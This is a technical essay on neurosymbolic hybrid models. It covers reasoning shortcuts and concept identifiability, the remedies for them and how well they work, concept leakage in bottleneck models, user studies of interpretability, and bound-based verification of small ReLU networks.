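The first equation forces $a_0=0$, and the second then forces $a_1=1$. The other two give $a_3=5-a_2$ and $a_4=6-a_2$. Since $a_3$ cannot be negative, $a_2$ can be anything from 0 to 5, which leaves six solutions. The last column shows the result each solution would give for a sum that was not in the training data.

| Images of 2 | Images of 3 | Images of 4 | Answer to 3 + 4 |
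|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| **2** | **3** | **4** | **7** |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In all six rows, the network gets every training sum right. In each of the five wrong rows, it misreads every 2, 3 and 4, which make up half of all the digits if the four sums are equally common.

Real networks do fall into this trap. The benchmark MNIST-Half also trains on selected pairs of the digits 0 to 4. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* reports that DeepProbLog got 98.2% of its sums right there but only 42.8% of its digits, and just 5.8% of the sums when the test used new combinations of digits. (*Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes an alternative to DeepProbLog, which comes up again below.)

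### When the answers determine the concepts

Concepts are identifiable if unlimited training data would leave only the intended grounding. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, turn this into a counting problem. Let $\beta(c)$ be the answer that the rules give for the concepts $c$, let $S$ be the combinations of true concepts that occur in the training data, and let $A$ be the groundings that the network is able to learn. A grounding $\alpha$ replaces the true concepts $g$ with $\alpha(g)$. The number of shortcuts is

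$$\#\{\alpha\in A:\ \beta(\alpha(g))=\beta(g)\ \text{ for every } g\in S\}-1$$

where the 1 stands for the intended grounding. Four things determine this number:

- **The rules.** If the answer for two yes-no concepts is $2c_1+c_2$, each of the answers 0, 1, 2 and 3 fits only one combination, so there are no shortcuts. If the answer is "$c_1$ or $c_2$", three combinations fit "yes".
- **The coverage of the data.** Adding 3 + 4 = 7 to the four sums leaves only the intended solution, while a million more images of the original four sums would still leave six.
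- **The family of networks.** A network that reads both images at once could choose its digits separately for each pair. The sums 0, 1, 5 and 6 can be made in 1, 2, 6 and 7 ways, so 84 groundings would fit instead of six.
- **The loss.** An extra penalty, for example for giving the same symbol to images that look different, can exclude groundings that fit all the answers.

With weak enough training data, the shortcut can be trivial. Marra and colleagues describe a task with three images in which the network learns only that the first two digits must add up to the third. Reading every image as 0 satisfies this rule. Even complete data do not always rule out shortcuts. The parity of two bits stays the same if both bits flip, so a network can read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 and still always get the parity right.

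*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) derives conditions under which a model that fits the answers perfectly must also have the right concepts. When the rules are fixed, the count above must be zero, meaning that the task has no shortcuts of this kind. Every input must also have definite concepts, and the rules must give exactly one answer for those concepts. Finally, the model must not become more certain of an answer by splitting its probability between concepts that lead to different answers. DeepProbLog meets this last condition.

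Without such conditions, accurate answers put no limit on how wrong the concepts can be. Marconato and colleagues' 2026 overview includes a theorem that if the network can represent any function and some answer in the data fits more than one combination of concepts, there is a network with zero loss on the answers and an arbitrarily large loss on the concepts. The loss on the concepts is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true combination, so it grows without limit as the network approaches certainty in another combination with the same answer.

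The error on sums limits the error on digits if one network reads each digit separately and the data includes doubles such as 2 + 2. If the network misreads a share $e$ of the images, it will misread both images of a double in the same way at a rate of roughly $e^2$, which makes the sum wrong. The error on digits is therefore at most about the square root of the error on sums. This guarantee is weak, since a 1% error on sums allows a 10% error on digits, but the error on digits must still approach zero as the error on sums does.

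An engineer can also count the shortcuts before training. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) provides a tool that turns the question into a logical formula and counts its solutions. For the parity of three bits with complete data, the tool finds 24 groundings, because swapping bits or flipping two of them never changes the parity. With a single training example, it finds 192.

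Such counts take a lot of computation for large tasks. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that deciding whether a task has no shortcuts is coNP-complete and that counting them is #P-complete. Checking whether any two concept values can trade places is quicker but can miss shortcuts. The paper constructs a case in which no such swap fits all the answers, but a longer cycle, in which several values each take the next one's place, does.

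### Answers and concepts on benchmarks

The benchmark suite rsbench, by Bortolotti and colleagues, collects tasks known to allow shortcuts. The table shows their results on three of these tasks. In the first, the training data contain only sums of two even digits or of two odd digits. In the second, a model decides whether coloured shapes follow a certain pattern. In the third, it decides which actions are safe in artificial traffic scenes. Each cell gives the F1 score for the answers, then for the concepts. The last column gives the answer score after an emergency rule like the ambulance's replaces the original driving rules.

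| Model | Even or odd sums | Shape patterns | Driving | Driving in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.94 / 0.06 | 0.87 / 0.25 | 0.80 / 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.66 / 0.05 | 0.77 / 0.35 | 0.82 / 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.89 / 0.44 | 0.36 / 0.59 | 0.60 / 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Plain network | 0.57 / 0.07 | 0.72 / 0.33 | 0.93 / 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Network on CLIP features | 0.62 / 0.04 | 0.99 / 0.32 | 0.90 / 0.43 | 0.81 |

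The two hybrids had no concept labels, and their concepts were much worse than their answers on every task. The concept bottleneck model had labels for a few concepts, and these gave it the best concepts on every task, but its simple final layer produced poor answers on the two harder ones. The last two models have no named concepts, so the researchers had to extract some from the networks' internal activity, which makes those concept scores noisier.

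In the emergency column, both hybrids lost accuracy under the new rules. Despite their shortcuts, they lost far less than the plain network, which had no rules. The network built on CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions, lost the least.

These tasks were chosen because they allow shortcuts, so they cannot show how common shortcuts are elsewhere. BDD-OIA is more realistic, with over 20,000 dashcam images, 21 concepts and four actions. In the 2023 experiments by Marconato and colleagues, DeepProbLog scored 0.714 on the actions and 0.394 on the concepts. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* reports a concept score of 0.104 for DeepProbLog on the same dataset. Both studies find a large gap between the action and concept scores, but its size seems to depend heavily on the experimental setup.

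### What the remedies achieve and cost

In the four-sum example, a single correctly labelled 2 fixes $a_2=2$, and the other digits follow. Making the network predict products as well as sums also works. The product 2 × 3 = 6 requires $a_2(5-a_2)=6$, so $a_2$ must be 2 or 3, and 2 × 4 = 8 rules out 3. But the second task has to be well chosen, because three of the six solutions remain if the network only has to predict which of the two digits is larger.

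Reconstruction is a third option. A second network is trained to redraw each image from its symbol and some information about handwriting style, and the loss penalises bad copies. In all five wrong rows of the table, two different digits share a symbol (in the fourth row, for example, images of 2 and of 4 both become 3), so the copies would be poor. Reconstruction doesn't work for every task. If the only sums are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, the network can read 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 4, 1, 3 and 6, and every digit still has its own symbol. An entropy term, which rewards the network for using all the symbols about equally often, also discourages merging digits but doesn't determine which symbol belongs to which digit.

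A remedy that works in theory may fail because training doesn't find the intended solution. The 2023 study tested several remedies on the even or odd sums, always with a network that reads each digit separately. The table gives the F1 scores for the concepts.

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Logic Tensor Networks | Semantic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Reconstruction | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
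| Entropy term | 0.001 | 0.539 | 0.001 |
| Labels for some concepts | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.215 |
| Entropy term and labels | 0.880 | 0.986 | 0.415 |
| All three | 0.962 | 0.985 | 0.472 |

No single remedy was enough, but an entropy term and a few labels together nearly solved the problem for two of the three methods. The researchers suspect that the semantic loss did worse because a separate neural layer computes its answers, which gives the network more freedom. Training on several tasks worked for all three methods. With three pairs of digits, DeepProbLog's concept score was 0.000 when it learned only sums, 0.376 when it learned only products, and 0.998 when it learned both. This approach needs a second set of answers for the same images, and for many real problems nobody knows which second task would help.

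Architectural separation, meaning that the network processes each object on its own, takes almost no extra work when the objects are already in separate images. With complete data for digit addition, 96.7% of DeepProbLog models that read both images at once learned a shortcut, and none of those that read them separately did. In a street scene, however, someone must first draw boxes around the objects, or another network must find them, and that network makes mistakes.

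Labelling the concepts is the most direct remedy. On BDD-OIA, it raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 0.394 to 0.605 but lowered its answer score from 0.714 to 0.682, which suggests that part of the original accuracy depended on misusing the concepts. With 21 concepts and 16,082 training images, labelling every concept in every image takes about 338,000 judgements. Adding an entropy term requires no concept labels, and it raised the concept score to 0.481 without lowering the answer score.

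Editing the rules can also help. Marconato and colleagues suggest adding a rule that a light cannot be red and green at once. If a pedestrian appears in front of a green light, calling the pedestrian a red light breaks that rule. But this method needs an expert and suitable images, and it can't help with addition, whose rules are already complete. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) instead change how the rules connect to the network, by encoding rules and constraints in a single matrix. They find that such design choices matter a great deal.

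Recent work tries to get more use out of each label. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses one labelled image per digit as an anchor and compares new images with these anchors. This requires images of the same concept to resemble each other more than they resemble anything else, which is true of digits but less so of "obstacle on the road". According to the 2026 overview, neither such anchors nor ordinary concept labels have prevented every shortcut on BDD-OIA.

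### Networks that report their doubt

If a shortcut cannot be ruled out, the network's predictions could at least reflect uncertainty about the concepts the shortcut affects. In the four-sum example, the data don't determine which of the six solutions is right, so a well-calibrated network would classify images of 0 and 1 with certainty and divide its probability for an image of 2 equally among the digits 0 to 5. Standard hybrids instead tend to settle on one solution with very high confidence.

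The usual assumption that concepts are independent is part of the reason. Suppose that a network assigns a probability of 1/6 to each of the digits 0 to 5 for an image of 2, and does the same for an image of 3. If the two readings are independent, they add up to the correct sum, 5, only one time in six, so the loss is high. To give the right sum every time, the readings would have to be linked, so that the second digit is 4 whenever the first is 1, and so on. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) proves that models with independent concepts cannot represent uncertainty over some combinations of concepts. Training therefore pushes these models to be more certain than they should be.

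Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* by training several networks to fit the same answers while rewarding them for disagreeing about the concepts. If one network reads pedestrians as red lights and another reads red lights as pedestrians, their average is uncertain about both but still certain about green lights, on which all the networks agree. Five to ten networks are usually enough, but training them takes five to ten times as much computation as training one.

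*Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* instead uses a single network that fills in the concepts step by step, so that later ones can depend on earlier ones. The table compares the methods on MNIST-Half. Calibration error measures the gap between a model's confidence in its digit predictions and its accuracy.

| Model | Sums right | Digits right | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 98.2% | 42.8% | 69.4% |
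| BEARS with DeepProbLog | 99.2% | 43.3% | 36.8% |
| Diffusion model | 99.1% | 71.2% | 4.6% |

BEARS did not identify the digits more accurately, but it had much lower confidence in its mistakes. The diffusion model improved both accuracy and confidence. On the harder even or odd sums, it was also well calibrated, but its concept accuracy was still only 20%. A doctor or driver can't do much with a trace in which most of the concepts are uncertain. Developers can still use the uncertainty to direct their labelling budget to the least certain concepts.

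### Learning the rules as well

Hybrids that learn their own rules have more ways to go wrong, because a wrong grounding can combine with a wrong rule. Marconato and colleagues' overview gives the example of a model that must decide whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training data include every combination of even and odd except an even digit followed by an odd one. The model can turn each digit into 0 if it is even and 1 if it is odd, then subtract the second from the first. This gives the correct answers, 0, 0 and 1, for the three combinations in the training data, but gives −1 instead of 1 for the fourth.

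Bortolotti and colleagues found in 2025 that existing methods often fail to recover the right concepts and rules in this setting, even when several remedies are combined. Concept labels can make the concepts accurate but leave the rules wrong. So even readable rules that systems such as LoH extract from images need to be tested on combinations absent from training.

### Concept leakage

A concept bottleneck model is trained with labelled concepts, so it is less likely to confuse a pedestrian with a red light. But the exact number it passes on for each concept can still carry information beyond that concept, a problem known as leakage.

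For example, imagine a set of patients who all have round bacteria, half of them Neisseria. Suppose the network outputs 0.98 for "round" when the organism is Neisseria and 0.90 when it is not. Both numbers count as "round", so the concept predictions are 100% accurate. If the final layer multiplies this number by 100 and subtracts 94, the results are 4 and −4, which give probabilities of Neisseria of 98% and 2%. The model is almost always right, but its explanation, "because the organism is round", is worthless because it is equally true of the patients who don't have Neisseria.

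Leakage also makes human corrections unreliable. If a technician confirms that an organism is round and sets the concept to exactly 1, the sum becomes 6 and the model gives Neisseria a 99.8% probability, whether or not the patient has it. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that corrections can lower accuracy for this reason. It measures leakage by how far a model's accuracy exceeds the best accuracy possible from the true concepts. In the example, that limit is 50%, so nearly half of the model's accuracy comes from leakage.

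*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) expresses the same idea with mutual information $I$, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A predicted concept $\hat C$ leaks information about the answer $Y$ if

$$I(\hat C;Y)>I(C;Y)$$

where $C$ is the concept's true value. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied such a measure to four designs trained on the same task. A model without leakage would score zero. The standard bottleneck scored 0.052, a version that describes each concept with a list of numbers scored 0.098, and a probabilistic version scored 0.108. The fourth design, an energy-based model, scored only 0.002, but for a bad reason. It predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so it has no need to hide information in them. A low leakage score is reassuring only if the answer really depends on the concepts. These figures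 come from one training run per design, so the small difference between the second and third designs may not mean much.

Another test uses concepts that should be irrelevant. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) ranks the concepts by how strongly their true values are related to the answer and starts with the weakest. It then trains one simple classifier on these concepts' true values and another on their predicted values. If the predicted values give better answers, they must contain information that the true values lack. In one of the paper's illustrations, a model that classifies people as male or female encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young".

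The simplest remedy for leakage is to round each concept to 0 or 1 before computing the answer, which *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes as an improvised way to create a real bottleneck. In the Neisseria example, rounding would remove the leak and reduce accuracy to 50%. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) reports another proposal, which is to add unnamed concepts to hold the remaining information, on the theory that leakage comes from having too few concepts. That may keep the named concepts cleaner, but part of the answer then depends on concepts nobody can interpret. Some of the accuracy that bottlenecks appear to retain on photographs may come from leakage, so a comparison with black-box models is more informative if it also includes rounded concepts.

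### Labels from vision-language models

Vision-language models make concept labelling practical on a large scale, as De Santis and colleagues showed with GPT-4.1. Whether this solves the grounding problem depends on the kind of mistakes in the labels. In the four-sum example, if a labeller recognised 80% of the 2s and mislabelled the rest at random, its labels would still favour the intended solution over the other five. But if a labeller consistently called cyclists pedestrians, the network would learn to do the same, and more labels from that labeller would not correct the error.

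The evidence so far is mixed. Marconato and colleagues expect pretraining to help with simple concepts such as colour and shape, because a model has to tell these apart to match millions of images with their captions. But they cite studies from 2025 in which such models failed to recognise some basic visual concepts, and they warn that automatic labels can add a lot of noise.

Accurate labels would not guarantee that symbols mean what their names say either. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* stresses that even accurate concepts can leak. Marconato and colleagues describe a related problem from a 2025 study in which language models wrote both the concepts and a program to solve a task. The models sometimes achieved high accuracy even though their symbols were badly grounded.

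De Santis and colleagues tested their concepts against labels from GPT-4.1. If GPT-4.1 applies a dermatological term incorrectly, the bottleneck can reproduce the error and still get a perfect score. Developers who use automatic labels therefore need some human labels to check them against.

### When to believe a trace

The symbolic part of a trace is reliable whenever the rules actually compute the answer. Accurate answers provide very little evidence that its concepts are true of the world, so that has to be checked separately. For a small task, developers can count the possible shortcuts. Finding none is good evidence, provided that the model fits the data almost perfectly and new inputs resemble the training data. For a larger task, they can train several networks and compare their concepts. Disagreement reveals a problem, but the networks may also agree only because they all found the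 same shortcut.

The best evidence comes from testing the network on images whose concepts people have labelled and scoring each concept separately. If a network recognises the pedestrian in all of 200 randomly chosen images that contain one, its error rate on such images is very probably below 1.5%. Testing 21 concepts this way takes about 4,200 labels, whereas labelling the training data would take 338,000. Concepts that lead to the same decision must also appear separately in some of the test images. For example, pedestrians on streets without traffic lights would reveal the driving shortcut, which the test would miss if every pedestrian stood next to a red light.

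For a concept bottleneck model, developers should also check that rounding the concept values leaves the answers mostly unchanged and that correcting a wrong concept improves the answers. They should repeat all of these tests when the kind of input changes. If the rules change, as they did for the ambulance, the old test may not have covered the distinctions the new rules depend on. Formal proofs about a hybrid depend on the same evidence, because a proof that a car always stops for "pedestrian" protects people only if the network applies that symbol to them.

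## Can people understand the rules that a hybrid uses?

A person may be unable to follow a hybrid's rules even when each symbol's name matches its meaning. Chen (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Neurosymbolic AI Approaches to Interpretable Logical Reasoning*, built a variant of the differentiable logic network, in which every unit ends up as a single logic gate, and trained it on a dataset of 286 breast cancer cases. The network has 640 gates, in five layers of 128, and anyone can look up what each gate does. But Chen argues that a person cannot follow a line of reasoning with 640 gates, and that a large network of this kind is no more interpretable to people than a language model.

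Chen did not test this with people. A table in the same paper marks the 640-gate network as interpretable and an ordinary network with 16 neurons as not interpretable. The label seems to depend on the kind of unit a network has, regardless of whether a person could follow the whole network.

The number of gates is only part of the difficulty. Each gate has two inputs, so a unit in the last layer depends on at most 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 gates. But that layer has 128 units, the connections between layers are random, and the intermediate results have no names. MYCIN also had hundreds of rules, but their conditions had medical names, and a doctor could ask about one step at a time.

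Rules with named conditions can still mislead people. Suppose a decision tree outputs "yes" if the organism is gram-negative and round, or if the patient has a rash and a fever, and it checks the four findings in that order. If the organism is gram-negative but not round, and the patient has a rash and a fever, the path through the tree lists all four findings, although the rash and fever are enough to settle the answer. A doctor who reads the path might think that the organism's shape mattered. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) notes that such paths can contain any number of unnecessary conditions, and finds flaws of this kind in rules produced by well-known software. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) adds that a tree that breaks a simple diagonal boundary into many small steps can be as uninformative to a person as a network's weights.

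### Who decides what is readable

These arguments are about what people can understand, but researchers rarely test such arguments on people. Michel–Delétie and Sarker reviewed 54 papers from 2021 and 2022 that used neural-symbolic methods to make AI more trustworthy, nearly all by making it more interpretable. They name five that include user studies. They write that researchers generally assess the interpretability of their own systems, and that existing user studies follow no common standard, which makes methods hard to compare.

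In their larger review, Stan and colleagues also found few experiments with people, and they warn that "symbolic form alone does not guarantee interpretability". Their example is a decision tree ten levels deep, which could overwhelm a layperson. Reaching one decision takes at most ten questions, but the whole tree can be as large as the one for ten-bit parity.

A test of understanding can also easily measure something else. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), participants used an explanation to decide whether to follow a digital assistant's advice. They were supposed to ignore the advice if the highlighted path in a decision tree included an irrelevant feature, such as rush-hour traffic. A few participants found it easier to memorise all the correct explanations than to learn the rule, so the researchers changed some of the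 explanations.

The results of *Editable XAI* (2026) cannot show how well people in general read rules, because the study taught participants to read rules and then screened them with questions, such as whether a 30-year-old who works 50 hours a week counts as having a high income. This was a sensible way to test the study's tool, which lets users edit a system's rules.

### Learning a task from a machine's rules

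In 1988, the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed a demanding test that distinguishes three levels of machine learning, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains. A weak learner improves its predictions by learning from data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols. An ultra-strong learner communicates it in a form that makes people measurably better at the task than studying the data alone would.

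Muggleton and colleagues first demonstrated the ultra-strong level experimentally in 2018. Their participants could not reliably work out a relational concept (one that depends on how objects are connected) from examples, but they could apply it to new cases when given a definition learned by an inductive logic programming system. The system had no neural network, but the result should also apply to hybrids such as ∂ILP that produce rules in the same form.

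Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, then asked whether a machine's rules can also make people worse at a task. They measured the effect of an explanation as

$$E_{ex}=C_{ex}-C$$

where $C$ is people's average accuracy on new cases after they study only the examples, and $C_{ex}$ is their accuracy after they also study an explanation based on the learned rules. If accuracy is 70% without the explanation and 60% with it, the effect is −10 points and the explanation is harmful.

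The task was a disguised version of tic-tac-toe. Players take turns occupying cells on a map of islands and win by holding three cells on the same island or three pieces of the same resource. Participants saw a position and chose between two moves, so guessing would be right half the time. Some also received explanations in words and pictures, which the researchers generated from learned rules.

One correct rule for a move can be much harder to use than another. For positions where the player can force a win in two moves, an earlier learning system, MIGO, found a rule that amounts to "make a move after which your opponent cannot win immediately, and after which every reply leaves you a winning move". If the move leaves five marks on the board, the opponent has four replies and the player has three moves after each, so checking the rule can mean imagining 12 continuations. Ai and colleagues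 gave their system, MIPlain, the concept of a pair, meaning two marks in a line whose third cell is empty. Its rule is to make a move after which you have two pairs and your opponent has none, which a person can check by looking at the board once.

Ai and colleagues call the useful range a "cognitive window", which limits both how complex the rules can be and how much a person has to keep in mind while applying them. Compared with people who learned without help, participants who received rules within the window did significantly better, and those who received rules outside it did significantly worse. The rules hurt performance when there were too many possibilities to search and no shortcut like the pair. The training examples contained no errors, so noisy data did not cause this harm.

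The order of teaching can also matter. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) finds that, for some pairs of tasks, people understand more if they learn one before the other, and that presenting concepts in order of increasing complexity helps. Explaining an earlier task can also improve understanding of a later one. Fluent wording alone does not seem to make an explanation effective, since *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) finds that explanations generated by language models are not yet enough to teach people a strategy for active learning, which means choosing informative examples to ask about.

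### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

Someone who works alongside a system usually wants to know when to trust its answer, which is different from learning to do the task alone. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the most informative experiments on this. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model.

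The researchers randomly divided the first experiment's 1,250 participants into five groups of about 250. One group had no model. The other four saw a linear regression that used either two features (floor area and the number of bathrooms) or eight, and saw either its coefficients or only its output. The predictions were the same in all four groups, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

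After 10 practice apartments, participants saw 12 new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for them were much too high.

People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than they were, so following it would have helped, but they followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box followed theirs. On the two unusual apartments, people who could see the coefficients were less likely to correct the model's mistakes than people who could not. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to the US median, gave much the same results.

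In the third experiment, participants estimated each price before they saw the model and then had a chance to revise their estimate. Researchers usually measure such a revision as

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{second estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{model's prediction}-\text{first estimate}}$$

so someone who moves from $800,000 to $900,000 after seeing a prediction of $1,000,000 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The weight was about the same for the clear two-feature model as for the opaque eight-feature one. However, people who saw the coefficients corrected the model's errors better than they had in the earlier experiments, perhaps because they had looked at the apartment before all the details of the model distracted them.

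The fourth experiment tested this explanation by showing some participants a note that pointed out the unusual apartments. Participants who didn't get the note were again less likely to correct the mistakes if they saw the coefficients, but this difference almost disappeared among those who did get it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the extra detail probably overloaded people and made them overlook the odd combination of rooms.

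These models had coefficients instead of rules, so the result may not carry over to hybrids. A long list of rules could overload people in the same way. But a trace that shows the one condition that failed, as MYCIN's log did, might work like the note and draw attention to the right place. In either case, a developer cannot assume that people who can predict a system's output will also notice its errors.

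Michel–Delétie and Sarker also cite an experiment that compared black-box models with models researchers call interpretable on two real public-policy problems. It tested whether people could predict a model's output and identify its most important feature, and asked how well they thought they understood the model. The black-box models could be as understandable as the interpretable ones. The experimenters suggest that interpretable models may be harder to understand than researchers assume, and that more information about a model can confuse people.

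Making a system's mistakes more regular may help people understand it more than showing its internals. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that a study with 25 participants identified three ways to improve people's mental models of a system: removing irrelevant features, making errors less random and simplifying the decision boundary. Crisp rules over a few named concepts could help with all three, provided the network recognises the concepts consistently. Zewe also reports that CW-Net's concepts help people predict when a self-driving car will make a mistake, which is some evidence in favour of concept-based explanations.

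### Correcting a system through its concepts

Stan and colleagues list a user's ability to overrule a concept among the main benefits of concept bottlenecks. This helps only if the user notices that a concept's value is wrong and knows the right one, and if the model responds sensibly to the change. The model may not do so if its concepts leak.

Developers can measure the best case by replacing every wrong concept with its correct label, but a real user will miss some errors and introduce others. Suppose that 10% of a model's answers are wrong, each because of one wrong concept, so that perfect correction would remove every error. If a user corrects half of these answers but spoils 3% of those that were right, the error rate falls only to 5% + 2.7% = 7.7%. If the user spoils 6%, the error rate rises to 10.4%, which is worse than with no corrections.

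The apartment experiments suggest that noticing the error is the hard part. Concepts may make this easier than coefficients do, because someone who sees "red light" next to a picture of a street with no traffic lights can tell that something is wrong without understanding the driving rules. This advantage depends on the user being able to see the network's input. A loan officer who reads "stable income" in a trace would have to look up the applicant's records to check it.

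Editing a rule has wider consequences than correcting a concept, because it changes every later decision the rule applies to. Stan and colleagues therefore recommend that organisations decide who may edit a system's knowledge, who reviews the edits and how the changes spread.

### Preferring and trusting readable models

People often prefer simple models even when they are less accurate. In *Explainability Versus Accuracy of Machine Learning Models*, Hammann and Wouters (2025) gave cost experts at a German car manufacturer several versions of a task from their own work, estimating the cost of a new product. In most situations, the experts preferred linear regression or a method based on similar past cases to gradient-boosted regression, which was more accurate but harder to explain. Explainability mattered more to them early in development, for unpredictable projects, and when the estimate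 was far from the target cost. Hammann and Wouters argue that uncertainty makes people want to question a model and compare its results with their own knowledge. This is a good reason to prefer a readable model, but the study measured the experts' preferences, not their understanding of the models.

Opinions about rules are also divided. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study of loan decisions, 12 participants described rule-based explanations as useful and easy to understand, and 12 said they were hard to understand because they gave no reasoning for the rules. MYCIN's users had run into the same problem.

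People can come to trust a system more without understanding it better. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* reports that explanations based on rules or examples often made people rely more on a system's predictions, including wrong ones. Michel–Delétie and Sarker cite a study in which people working with an AI system became faster but less accurate when it explained its predictions, and another in which explanations helped novices but not necessarily experts.

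Some of this over-reliance may come from how people read rules. Stan and colleagues describe a review of 20 cognitive biases that can distort the interpretation of rule-based models. For example, readers may give too much weight to a particular number in a rule, or favour rules that confirm what they already believe. A rule that is easy to read can therefore still mislead someone about how reliable the system is.

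Relying more on a model can help. People would have made better estimates for the ordinary apartments if they had followed the model more closely. An explanation that increases trust in both right and wrong predictions can therefore improve average accuracy when the model is better than the user, but it makes the user worse at catching the model's errors. A hospital that employs a doctor to catch a system's errors needs explanations that make the doctor more sceptical specifically of its bad predictions.

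### How short a rule has to be

Shorter explanations did better in both experiments, though the experiments measured different things. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* describes a study in which 100 participants were slower and less satisfied when explanations were longer, repeated variables or introduced more new ideas. In *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025), people read explanations of how a program had scheduled two meetings. They favored explanations that cited two people's preferences over those that cited three, and favored them much more strongly over those that cited four.

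*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) reports that Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a strict maximum of 32 concepts per explanation. In their study, the largest group of participants preferred fewer than 16, and participants were most accurate when explanations had no more than eight.

This is close to the psychologist George Miller's 1956 estimate that people can hold about seven items, give or take two, in short-term memory. Ai and colleagues report that an early program that learned chess endgames from examples used the same range to limit the number of rules in each definition. They also mention that chess experts had trouble understanding an earlier decision tree for endgames because it was so complex. But Miller's items can be meaningful groups, so eight is not a fixed limit on the number of conditions. Someone who knows what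 a pair is can treat three cells on a board as one item.

By this standard, many hybrids explain single decisions briefly enough, including the five-concept bottlenecks of De Santis and colleagues and LoH's rules for the census table. But LoH's rules contain about 60 conditions in total. To predict what the model would do for any applicant, a reader has to combine them, and the apartment and game experiments give little reason to expect people to do that well. The evidence therefore best supports a modest use of symbolic explanations, in which a short, correct rule in familiar terms helps a person apply a concept or choose a move, and the person can check the rule without searching through many possibilities.

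## Can a hybrid be validated more firmly than a neural network?

Understanding a system is different from being able to guarantee something about it. A program can prove that a network never gives a certain output over some range of inputs, even if nobody understands how the network works. MYCIN's rules were readable, but nobody could prove its conclusions correct. A hybrid whose rules are hard to read might therefore still be worth building if it is easier to validate.

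Testing means running a system on examples and counting its mistakes. Any system can be tested, but the results cover only the examples tried and what can be inferred statistically about similar ones. Formal verification means proving that, for every input in some range, a system meets a specification, which is a precise statement of what it must or must not do. Enforcement means checking each output as the system runs and blocking any that break the specification.

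### Bounding the output of a small network

Many networks use ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, instead of the function $\sigma$. Here is an invented network with one hidden layer of two such units:

$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2),\qquad y=0.1+h_1-2h_2$$

The network answers "yes" if $y$ is above zero. If both inputs are 0.5, $y$ is 1.1. To check whether the answer could change if each input moved by up to 0.1, a program can compute lower and upper bounds on every quantity in the network. Both inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so $h_1$ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and $h_2$ between 0 and 0.2. The output is therefore at least 0.1 + 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.5, so the answer stays "yes" for every input in this range. There are infinitely many such inputs, so testing could not cover them all.

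If the inputs can move by up to 0.2, the same calculation gives a lower bound of 0.1 + 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.1, which is too low to prove that the answer is always "yes". The true minimum is 0.3. The bound is too low because it combines the smallest $h_1$, which requires both inputs to be low, with the largest $h_2$, which requires $x_1$ to be high. Splitting the range of $x_1$ at 0.5 and bounding each half separately gives lower bounds of 0.3 and 0.1, which prove that the answer is always "yes". The best verification programs use tighter bounds than these and split repeatedly, a method called branch and bound.

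The number of pieces can double with each split. Exact verification is NP-hard, and a problem set in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) shows why. Its designer turns a logical formula into a network with one hidden layer, in which each input stands for a yes-no variable. One output reaches 1 if the formula is true, and the other rises above zero if any input is not exactly 0 or 1. Proving that no input can bring the first output to 1 while keeping the second at zero is the same as proving that the formula has no solution. A program that could verify every network quickly could therefore solve a standard NP-complete problem quickly.

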